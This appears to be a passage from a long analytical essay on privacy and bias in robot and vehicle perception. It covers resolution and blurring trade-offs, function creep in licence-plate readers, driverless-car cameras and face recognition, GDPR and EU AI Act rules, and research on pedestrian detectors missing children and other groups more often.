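Low resolution hides faces only beyond a certain distance. Suppose a camera with 20 pixels per degree keeps every fourth pixel in each direction. A face six metres away shrinks from 31 pixels wide to about eight, but a face two metres away is still 23 pixels wide. An adult 20 metres away is now about 25 pixels tall, which makes the person harder to detect. The resolution needed to detect distant pedestrians may therefore be enough to recognise nearby ones.

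A depth camera records distance instead of colour, so it hides skin tone and the colour of clothes, but it still captures height, build and gait. It also cannot show whether a traffic light is red. The recognizer used depth differently, blanking out everything beyond a set distance before looking for faces. A street robot could ignore people more than 20 metres away, but a cyclist at 30 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 2.4 seconds.

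Blurring faces keeps most of the scene intact, but the system has to find every face first. In tests by Jana, Molnar and colleagues, the face detector missed 16.1 percent of faces in pictures of a head turning. Software can also, in theory, undo some kinds of blur exactly if the resolution stays the same, so Darkly blurs the picture and then releases only the outlines. Even a perfect blur leaves build and clothing visible, and it may hide whether a pedestrian has seen the robot.

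A driving study by He and colleagues provides some evidence on how low resolution affects driving. They shrank the camera pictures, enlarged them back to their original size and gave them to a driving model, which they also tested without any pictures. They measured the error of the planned path on recorded drives, and collisions in a simulator where the car's actions changed the next camera pictures.

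| Visual input | Path error, recorded drives | Collisions, interactive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.311 m | 76.6% |
| Resolution cut by 50% | 0.316 m | 78.0% |
| Resolution cut by 75% | 0.318 m | 83.9% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 m | 85.0% |
| 90% of visual tokens dropped at random | 0.322 m | 78.8% |
| Random noise instead of a picture | 0.323 m | 73.7% |
| No picture | 0.333 m | 79.3% |

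With the largest cut in resolution, path error rose by less than 3 percent, but collisions rose by 8.4 percentage points. An engineer who tested a low-resolution camera only on recorded drives would probably have approved it.

However, the collision figures do not show that driving needs high resolution. The model crashed in three-quarters of the tests even with clear pictures, so it is a poor guide to what a competent driver needs. It crashed less often with no picture than with a very coarse one, and least often with random noise, although with noise it left the road more often. Missing detail alone cannot explain this pattern. The researchers did not retrain the model on low-resolution pictures, so the unfamiliar input may have caused errors.

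Discarding information after the backbone had processed the picture was less harmful. Dropping 90 percent of the visual tokens at random raised the collision rate by only 2.2 points. This mildly supports letting the perception module see everything and restricting its output. But random dropping doesn't protect any particular attribute, and the result comes from only one model.

### Adding fields, combining outputs and changing the backbone

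A minimal output is likely to gain fields over time. The team that writes the robot's braking software may ask for a "child" label after a near miss, and the marketing team may ask for ages. If the company refuses new fields by default, each team has to justify its request. The company can then test what the new field reveals when combined with the existing ones, and release it only to the component that needs it.

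The delivery company also has to control who can approve requests. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that someone without access to a file may still be able to change its permissions. An auditor who wants to know whether the marketing team can get pedestrians' ages must therefore find out who can add fields as well as who receives them now. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend requiring two separate keys for sensitive access. The company could, for example, require approval from both its safety team and its privacy officer.

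In the recognizer design, users decide whether to grant an app's request, using a video that shows what the app would see. The researchers tested these videos on 462 people, and for each of the three recognizers shown, at least 80 percent of viewers identified the main thing the app could see. This works for someone who buys a game, but a pedestrian has no chance to refuse a delivery robot's request. The researchers left the privacy of bystanders for later work.

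Outputs can reveal more together than separately. In Xu and Ayday's third task, one option sends the target's coordinates. A service that also received the boxes for collision checking could find the box at those coordinates and guess what the object is from the box's size. Xu and Ayday did not test combined or repeated outputs, so their scores may understate how much a service could learn from several outputs.

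Rounding also hides less detail when the module repeats a measurement. Suppose the delivery robot measures a pedestrian's height with a typical error of 5 centimetres, then rounds it to the nearest 10. If the errors in 50 frames are independent, averaging the rounded values gives the height to within about a centimetre. The module could prevent this by rounding each person's height once and reusing that value.

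A new backbone changes the whole embedding, so engineers have to repeat every leakage test and refit any method that removes attributes. A list of named fields is more stable, since a better backbone cannot add a skin-tone field, but it can make the existing fields more informative. If the error in height falls from 10 centimetres to 3, the height field distinguishes children from short adults more reliably.

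Training can also change what a field contains. If engineers train the perception module and the controller together to improve driving, the module may learn to report children as slightly closer than they are, because this makes the robot slow down. The position field would then also carry information about age. Training the module only to match measured positions stops rewarding this error, and rounding the positions limits how much extra information the field can carry.

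## New uses for installed systems, and the legal duty to minimise data

A company that limits what its robots pass on today can still find a new use for the data next year. Suppose 100 delivery robots each record eight hours of video a day. To count pedestrians by age group from one day's video, the company would need 100 people to watch for a full working day. If the robots have already stored an embedding of every pedestrian, a probe could produce the count in minutes at almost no cost.

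### How function creep differs from innovation

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but Koops (2021) found in *The concept of function creep* that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system properly does.

On this definition, a new use counts as function creep only if it changes what the system is for without people recognising the change. The delivery robots are still doing the same job if they get better at seeing cyclists at night, but they become a survey tool if the company starts selling counts of pedestrians by age. Koops would call this creep if the company treated it as a routine upgrade. If the company announced the plan and let people debate it, it would be an openly contested innovation, though it might be just as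 objectionable.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that the word "creep" makes repurposing sound like an exception, when developers build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed. His example is a system that controls workers' entry to company grounds, which an employer can also use to track attendance or check for face masks. The objection is especially strong for general-purpose backbones, because engineers choose them for the number of tasks they can serve.

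Kornweitz also argues that a possible use can do harm before anyone adopts it. The World Food Programme holds biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

### Why small steps escape review

The law review article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) distinguishes "nicks", which expose people a little more but carry little immediate risk, from "chops", which cause serious harm at once. Face recognition in one grocery shop is a nick, but it would be oppressive if every building used it. *Privacy Nicks* argues that American law ignores nicks because it focuses on immediate harm, readily treats people as having consented, and does not add up the effects of separate decisions. The law also bases privacy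 protection on what people expect, so each step that people get used to makes the next one easier to justify.

For example, if regulators review only changes that extend a system's reach by at least 10 percent, a company that extends it by 5 percent at a time can double the reach in 15 steps without a review.

Political incentives work the same way. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason about slippery slopes in general, argues that opponents of a small change may keep quiet to avoid looking like extremists. Academics and journalists also have less reason to criticise a decision that changes little and is only slightly wrong.

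Personal information used to have some protection even without any law, because it was expensive to collect. *Privacy Nicks* calls this protection obscurity, meaning that people are less likely to look for information that is hard to find or understand. Cheap perception systems remove this protection by making the information easier to obtain.

### Licence-plate cameras that can search by description

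Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates, mostly to police forces and other local customers. The company counts more than 120,000 of them across the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* describes a feature called Vehicle Fingerprint, which also records a car's make, body style, roof rack and bumper stickers. A newer tool, FreeForm, lets police search for vehicles and people by their appearance, according to Chemello's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026). Flock may use a different method, but models like CLIP make such searches easy because they can compare stored pictures with any phrase, such as "red backpack", without a label created in advance.

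Another new use required no change to the software. Police departments can open their Flock data to other departments nationwide. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that it emerged in May 2025 that local officers were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Flock had built the network, each department had chosen to share its data, and individual officers agreed to search for ICE, but no single body had to approve the combined result.

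The system prompts officers for a reason for each search, but this has been a weak check. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, quotes the ACLU's Chad Marlow, who has seen entries such as "hehehe" and "LOL". The ACLU campaigns against these networks, so it is not a neutral source. Flock replied that it is the only major supplier of plate readers without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. That does not answer the complaint that ICE gets access through local police. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, also points out that the cameras do not recognise faces and that customers own the images.

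The backlash against Flock's plate readers has been considerable. The Week's *Tools of surveillance* reports that 21 groups, including the Los Angeles Police Department, stopped using Flock or began phasing it out in July 2026 alone. A Republican senator opened an investigation, and a Republican congressman introduced a bill to make federal agencies get a warrant for plate-reader data. *Privacy Nicks* had predicted that plate readers would become unremarkable, as security cameras did. That has not happened so far, but most of the resistance came after the network was very large.

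### Police requests for driverless-car footage

Waymo's cars have up to 29 cameras, which they need for driving, but the recordings can also serve as evidence. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that police investigating a 2025 hit-and-run in Los Angeles used video from a Waymo taxi that had a clear view of the crime. During protests there that year, people vandalised Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that police would use the footage, though there is no evidence that police did so.

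In July 2026, Waymo itself called the police in San Mateo, California, about two 15-year-old passengers. According to the police, the company's systems had detected suspicious behaviour by the teenagers, who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the car. Waymo disabled the car, and the police released the teenagers to their parents.

Waymo decides whether to give police the footage they ask for, and it told Focal News that it generally requires a warrant or court order (*Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered*, 2026). In several cases around Phoenix, drivers hit Waymo's own cars and fled, and police closed or suspended the investigations without getting the video. Two outside experts suggested that Waymo might be protecting itself from liability, but they gave no evidence.

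A legal step like this keeps each new use from becoming almost effortless, but it depends largely on company policy. Narrowing the controller's input would not have changed any of these cases, because police wanted the recordings. A company can limit this use only by recording less, deleting sooner or refusing access.

### Face recognition added to consumer cameras

Amazon's Ring added a face-recognition feature called Familiar Faces to its home cameras. Hale (2026) reports in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* that the feature can store the facial data of anyone who comes into view. Ring decided to offer it and the camera's owner benefits, but visitors and passers-by have no say. A class action over the feature followed. Kimery (2026) reports in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* that the companies asked the court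 in September to dismiss it, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces.

Meta planned a similar feature for its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which already had a camera and an AI assistant. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the feature would let wearers identify people and get information about them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly wanted it to set the glasses apart from competitors' products and make the assistant more useful. An internal memo described the political climate in the United States as favourable for a launch, according to ARY News' *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year* (2026).

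In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put the code into its phone app while publicly saying it was still considering face recognition. Android Authority (2026) reported that the core components had been there since January but were not switched on. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's report, when the app was on more than 50 million phones, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). Meta's spokesman called the feature exploratory.

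Both companies added new recognition software, so these are cases of function creep but not, strictly, of surplus features. The new use was easy to add because the cameras were already installed and could be updated remotely. If a device already computes general-purpose embeddings, a new use may not even require an update.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is meant to prevent function creep by tying personal data to a purpose. A company must collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and any safeguards. It can also ask for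 consent to the new use.

These rules would not necessarily stop the delivery company from counting pedestrians by age. The GDPR treats further processing for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, so the company could argue that a count without individual records qualifies. Using the same embeddings to detect when a particular person walks past would be much harder to defend. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the limit by invoking national security.

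Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. A broad purpose, such as "improving our services", can make almost any data seem necessary, just as a demanding performance target can make almost any feature seem necessary. The requirement constrains a company only if the company first describes its purpose narrowly.

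Article 25 requires companies to build these principles into their systems. Data protection by design requires a company to build in suitable safeguards both when it chooses its technology and when it uses it, taking into account the risks, the cost and the state of the art. Data protection by default means that, unless someone changes the settings, the system processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who has access. Passing on a few named fields instead of an embedding is one way to comply.

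The duty to minimise data falls on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the delivery company. The GDPR only encourages software makers to help. So a company can be responsible for what a backbone extracts from its pictures even if another firm trained the backbone.

Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou propose police software that enforces purpose limits by stopping when a use may be incompatible with them and waiting for a person to review it. Kornweitz, who discusses the proposal, objects that stopping can also hurt people, for instance if they need the system to issue their documents. The proposal also assumes that designers can control how others use a system, which he considers the belief that allows creep. A hard limit on stored data depends less on later users' good intentions, because once the robots have deleted their embeddings, nobody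 can use them to count last year's pedestrians by age.

### Which attributes the law treats as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, data on health or sexual orientation, and biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely. Age and sex are not special categories, but they are still personal data when they relate to an identifiable person.

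The EU's AI Act also restricts particular uses. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets and some police work. The Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify someone, so body shape or a blurred face could count.

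| What a company infers about a pedestrian | GDPR special category | AI Act ban on biometric categorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity, from the face or body | Yes | No, but other rules restrict face recognition |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, for race |
| Skin tone | Not named, but may reveal racial origin | If used to infer race |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | No |
| Age or sex | No | No |

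The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not count tiredness as an emotion, so an employer may use a camera in a delivery van to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not to record which drivers seem resentful. The same facial features could support both uses, so whether the ban applies depends on what the employer uses them for. The ban does not cover a robot that infers the mood of a pedestrian in the street.

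Many systems not covered by these bans count as high-risk, including other emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by protected characteristics such as age. Their developers will have to meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. As of December 2026, the bans apply but most of the high-risk rules do not. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

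### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company that wants to check whether its robots stop less often for Black pedestrians needs to know which pedestrians are Black, and the GDPR makes that information hard to collect. The AI Act originally gave only developers of high-risk systems special permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias. The July amendment extends that permission to AI models and systems more generally.

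According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the processing must be strictly necessary, so the company has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first. The company must also pseudonymise (replace direct identifiers such as names in) any sensitive data it uses, control access, limit sharing and delete the data promptly.

This permission could help engineers who need race labels to audit a controller or to fit an eraser that removes race from embeddings. It may not cover removing race purely to protect privacy, because it is meant for correcting bias. It also creates a risk of function creep, since a dataset that records everyone's race has obvious other uses. The limits on access and the duty to delete the data are meant to reduce that risk.

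### Does the law cover an attribute that nobody uses?

The robot's embedding may reveal a pedestrian's race even though the company never tries to infer race from it. The GDPR applies to the embedding only if it is personal data, meaning it relates to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. An embedding stored with a time and place could often meet this test. Deleting the embedding within a second lowers the risk, but the GDPR covers using data as well as storing them.

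The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories of personal data broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing data on sexual orientation, because readers can infer it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the prohibition on processing such data can apply even if the company is not trying to learn the sensitive fact. By that reasoning, an embedding that reveals race might fall under Article 9 even if the controller ignores race.

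The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives more weight to purpose in its guidelines on video devices. It treats footage of someone in a wheelchair as special-category data under Article 9 only if a company analyses the footage to deduce facts about health. A shop can use a camera to guess customers' age and sex for advertising without falling under Article 9, as long as it doesn't create templates to identify them. Article 9 applies from the start if the shop wants to recognise a returning customer.

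The two positions are hard to reconcile for embeddings. If the possibility of an inference is enough, ordinary street video is also special-category data, because it shows skin colour, and few cameras could operate legally. If only purpose counts, a company can build up embeddings that reveal race without triggering the stricter rules until it decides to use them. The ordinary duties would still apply, so the company would have to explain why it needs to keep embeddings that contain so much information. These duties probably provide the stronger legal argument against surplus features, and unlike Article 9 they also cover age and sex.

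The narrower ban on biometric categorisation concerns systems whose purpose is to assign people to categories, so it probably does not cover an embedding built for driving, even if someone else could infer race from it.

Pending reforms could change the first step of this analysis. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. A delivery company might then argue that its embeddings of strangers are not personal data when it holds them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected the amendment in October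 2026. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, so the existing definition remained in force.

### When nobody can list what a model has learned

Data minimisation seems to require a company to know which data it processes. A company that uses an embedding cannot fully know this, because overlearning produces attributes that nobody asked for, and a probe can test only for attributes that someone has thought of. Kornweitz makes a similar point about purposes, arguing that a system's designers can't list all its possible functions because these depend on who uses it and where.

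Regulators have responded by asking for evidence about risk rather than a complete list. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board advised that developers can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use the model to identify people in the training data or extract their data through queries. Developers have to support a claim of anonymity with tests and documents. The opinion concerns people in the training data, not pedestrians whom a finished model observes, but regulators could assess stored embeddings in much the same way.

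The Commission's 2025 proposal would require developers to try to keep special-category data out of AI training and to remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from affecting outputs or reaching others. Some unwanted information could therefore remain inside a model, and the rules would focus on controlling what leaves it. However, developers would have to act only on data they identify, which could give them an incentive not to look for it.

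The amended AI Act shows how a law can cover abilities that developers did not intend. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. According to Orrick, the ban covers systems designed to produce such images and systems without reasonable safeguards where these outputs are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". A similar test for perception would make a company responsible for inferences it should have expected, such as age and sex from pictures of pedestrians, without requiring it to predict every obscure one. The EU has not adopted such a rule for embeddings.

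In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that lists of sensitive categories are unworkable because algorithms can infer sensitive facts from almost any data, and that the law should regulate harm and risk instead. This avoids having to decide whether an embedding "contains" race. But harm often becomes visible only after a new use has begun, and by then the cameras are installed and the data already exist.

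Koops recommends that organisations regularly compare what a system does with what it is supposed to do, and justify or limit any change. This review is much easier for the delivery company if its perception module outputs a short list of fields rather than an embedding. The company can then list which fields leave the module, who receives them and how long they are kept, even though it cannot list everything its backbone has learned.

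## Who pedestrian detectors miss, and why

A company can check the short list of fields a controller receives for personal attributes, but that check won't reveal pedestrians the detector missed. If a detector misses some groups more often than others, those groups are in more danger even when the controller treats every detected pedestrian identically. Tests of research detectors since 2019 have repeatedly found such a gap between children and adults. Results on skin tone are much less consistent, and one widely reported gap almost disappeared in the paper's revised version.

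### How researchers count a miss

A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score from 0 to 1. Researchers compare these boxes with hand-drawn ones. They measure overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Suppose the hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the overlap is 67 percent. The detector found this pedestrian by the usual standard of 50 percent overlap, but missed them by a stricter standard of 75 percent.

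A group's miss rate is the share of its members whom the detector fails to find:

MR = FN / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of people found and FN the number missed. The gap between two groups is the difference between their miss rates. A gap of 20 percentage points could mean that a detector misses 5 percent of adults and 25 percent of children, or 40 and 60 percent. In the first case it misses children five times as often, and in the second only one and a half times as often.

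The miss rate does not count false alarms, which are boxes with nobody in them. A detector that covered the picture with boxes would miss almost no one but would make the car brake constantly. Some studies therefore report average precision, a score that is high only if the detector finds most people and raises few false alarms.

### Skin tone and the fit of the box

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested detectors on BDD100K, a public collection of American driving scenes. The researchers divided pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, using a scale that predicts how easily skin burns in the sun. Even the same person labelled small figures differently on separate occasions, so the researchers kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians for testing.

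The reported gaps in average precision were 4 to 10 points, in favour of lighter skin. Their size depended heavily on how much a predicted box had to overlap the true one to count as a detection. At 75 percent overlap, eight ready-made detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 for darker-skinned ones. At 50 percent, the averages were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but fitted their boxes less tightly around darker-skinned people. A loose box can give the controller a slightly wrong position, which is much less dangerous than missing the pedestrian entirely.

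The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. The eight detectors were all trained on the same photographs and tested on the same 487 people, so their agreement is weak evidence about anyone else, though Wilson and colleagues take some confidence from seeing the same pattern in many models.

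The researchers ruled out the most obvious causes. The gap at 75 percent overlap remained when they left out people who were partly hidden. Darkness did not explain it either, since at night one detector did better on darker-skinned pedestrians, although there were only 15 of them. The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so the team retrained that detector with each darker-skinned example counting three times as much. Its score at 75 percent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned ones, so the gap shrank by only about a point.

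### Children in older detectors

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) provided the first evidence on age. It labelled the people in a standard set of street photographs as children or adults and as male or female, then compared the published results of 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 best. On average, the miss rate of those 24 was 7 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or 1.4 times as high. Most methods also missed women slightly more often than men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

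Only 7 percent of the 589 people in the pictures (about 41) were children, so a single child changes the miss rate for children by more than two points. One person did all the labelling, and most of the methods are now obsolete.

Brandão also found that the most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the next-best method. A company that chose a detector only because it had the smallest gap between child and adult miss rates could end up with one that misses more children.

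### A larger test and a revised result

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images from four driving datasets. Two people independently labelled age and sex, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. The last four detectors in the table specialise in pedestrians, while the others detect many kinds of object.

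| Miss rate | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
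| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and picture set. The two detectors that missed the fewest people overall had the largest relative gaps, missing about 5 percent of adults and 26 percent of children. More accurate detectors therefore missed fewer children but were not proportionally fairer.

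The test pictures contained only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. To check whether this imbalance distorted the comparison, the researchers repeated it with as few as a fifth of the adults. The gap remained significant for every detector, so the mix of people in the test did not cause it. The check does not show whether more children in the training pictures would have helped.

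The skin-tone result changed between versions of the paper. The original 2023 version, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a gap of 7.5 points against darker-skinned pedestrians. In the revised version, the average gap is 0.44 points in the opposite direction. Three detectors had statistically significant gaps, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often.

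Both versions use 3,513 skin-tone labels, so a larger sample can't explain the change. A difference in how the team ran or scored the detectors is more likely, but Li and colleagues give no reason with the new figures. The labels almost certainly come from Wilson and colleagues' earlier study, because its totals for BDD100K's training pictures are the same, at 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The two studies are therefore not independent. They also disagree less than their titles suggest, because the later one used the 50 percent overlap standard, at which the earlier one also found almost no gap.

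The small average combines two opposite patterns. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, while three of the four specialised ones missed darker-skinned people more often, though not significantly. The specialised detectors missed 43 to 65 percent of these people, even though they were large in the image and easy to see. No car could safely rely on such a detector, so an average that includes them is a poor guide to usable systems.

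Press reports still repeat the 7.5-point figure, and research papers contain errors too. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites the original version for the claim that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 study as finding 2.8 percent lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. That figure was the gap across all lighting conditions, and at night precision was higher for darker-skinned people.

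In the tests by Li and colleagues, darkness raised the miss rate more for women than for men. By day the average miss rates were almost equal, at 17.3 percent for women and 17.2 percent for men. At night they rose to 36.6 percent for women and 33.2 percent for men. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. Smaller bodies or darker clothes might be responsible, but Li and colleagues did not separate these causes. The gap between children and adults also seemed to grow at night, from 22 to 25 percentage points, but the percentages imply that the night pictures included only about 70 children, too few to establish such a small increase.

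### Newer tests

Later tests on photographs suggest that skin-tone gaps depend on which pictures researchers choose. *FACET* (2023) is a large set of photographs labeled for perceived skin tone on a ten-step scale. At 50 percent overlap, the detector DETR found 99.0 percent of people with the lightest skin and 98.2 percent of those with the darkest. At 75 percent overlap, it found 93.3 and 90.1 percent. As in the 2019 driving scenes, the gap was small for finding people and larger for fitting the box.

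Pathiraja and colleagues also ran DETR on these photographs and found that it was generally better at detecting people with lighter skin. When they kept only the pictures in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, DETR was better at detecting people with darker skin by most measures. They suggest that detection depends partly on who else is in the picture.

On a newer set of photographs, detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin, the opposite of the result in *FACET*. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the set, which contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people who had agreed to this use and reported their own characteristics. Accuracy also varied with pose, physical contact between people and how much of the body was visible. Among pictures that showed most of the body, the difference by skin tone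 was no longer significant for Faster R-CNN. So at least part of the apparent skin-tone gap came from how people appeared in the photographs.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested a recent detector, YOLO11, before using it to find people in hundreds of millions of web pictures. They found no systematic difference by gender or race, but they used two sets of ordinary photographs, so the result may not apply to distant pedestrians.

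These photographs offer little evidence about children. Xiang and colleagues included no one under 18. A detector found 98.3 percent of the people in *FACET*'s "younger" group, but that group isn't limited to children.

Pathiraja and colleagues avoided many of these problems by using a driving simulator. They filled a virtual town with copies of a single pedestrian, drove a car through it, and repeated the drive with other pedestrians and different amounts of fog. Skin tone and gender made little difference. DETR was consistently worse at detecting small bodies, though close to the car it was about as confident with small pedestrians as with large ones. The simulator had few figures, and the skin-tone comparison used only one for each skin tone, with only the face and hands uncovered.

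In clear weather, average recall (the share of people found, averaged over several overlap thresholds) differed by up to 9.5 points between body sizes. In the thickest fog, the largest difference was 5.0 points. Fog made everyone harder to detect, so the smaller gap did not mean that children were safer.

None of these detection tests used a detector built on a general-purpose backbone such as DINOv2. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, but only on how it describes people and scenes. They found, for example, that it disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with outdoor settings, but this does not show whether a CLIP-based detector would miss them. A larger backbone might find many more children than the older networks do, but better overall accuracy has not reliably removed the gap so far.

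### Pose, hidden legs and confidence

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied people's poses and what hides them, rather than who they are. They used street pictures from 31 European cities, showing 194,909 pedestrians who were each more than 60 pixels tall. The pictures had 17 points marked on each body, from which software could work out whether the knees or elbows were bent. The team tested eight detectors, counting only detections with a confidence score of at least 0.25. On average, the detectors missed 22.5 percent of pedestrians.

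| Comparison | Average difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, rather than bent or apart | +6.8 points |
| Arms straight, rather than bent at the elbow | +4.9 points |
| Side view, rather than front view | +3.0 points |
| Side view, rather than back view | +6.3 points |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, rather than visible | +21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, rather than visible | +12.2 points |
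| Eye, ear or nose hidden, rather than visible | +4.7 points |

Some of the harder cases are common in traffic. People waiting at a kerb often stand with their legs together, and people crossing in front of a car usually appear from the side. A parked car often hides the legs of someone about to step out from behind it.

The effects of pose remained when the team excluded everyone under 110 pixels tall, which means small bounding boxes don't explain them. Rarity doesn't fully explain them either. Straight arms were three times as common as bent ones in these pictures, but the detectors still missed people with straight arms more often. Training can reduce such gaps. Extra training on pictures of city pedestrians cut the leg-position gap for the small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a confidence threshold of 0.75. At that threshold, the detector still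 missed 57 percent of people, down from 62 percent.

The results depend heavily on the confidence threshold. The largest version of YOLOv12 missed 5.5 percent of pedestrians when the researchers kept every box, and 51.3 percent when they kept only those scoring at least 0.75. The gap for leg position rose from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Two teams using different thresholds could therefore test the same detector on the same pictures and report very different gaps. A different threshold could also change a skin-tone gap by several points, but there is no direct evidence that this explains the revision by Li and colleagues.

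### Why hiding age would not close the gap

Size is probably an important cause of the gap for children. With a camera that has 20 pixels per degree, an adult 1.75 metres tall is about 100 pixels tall at 20 metres, while a child 1.1 metres tall is only 63. If their proportions are similar, the child covers about 40 percent as many pixels and looks the same size as an adult 32 metres away. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. But they did not compare children and adults with boxes of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the 20-point gap is due to size.

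Children are also rare in the data, making up about 3 percent of the pedestrians with age labels in that study. Brandão points out that children are often at school when researchers take street pictures, and that they run, play and bend down more than adults. Low obstacles may add to the problem, since a parked car that hides an adult's legs could hide nearly all of a small child.

None of these causes requires the detector to represent age. It can miss a child because the child covers few pixels, just as it can miss a distant adult. Removing an age field from the robot's object list would not help, because a missed child has no entry in the list. A controller that depends only on this list cannot recover the missing information, by the data-processing inequality.

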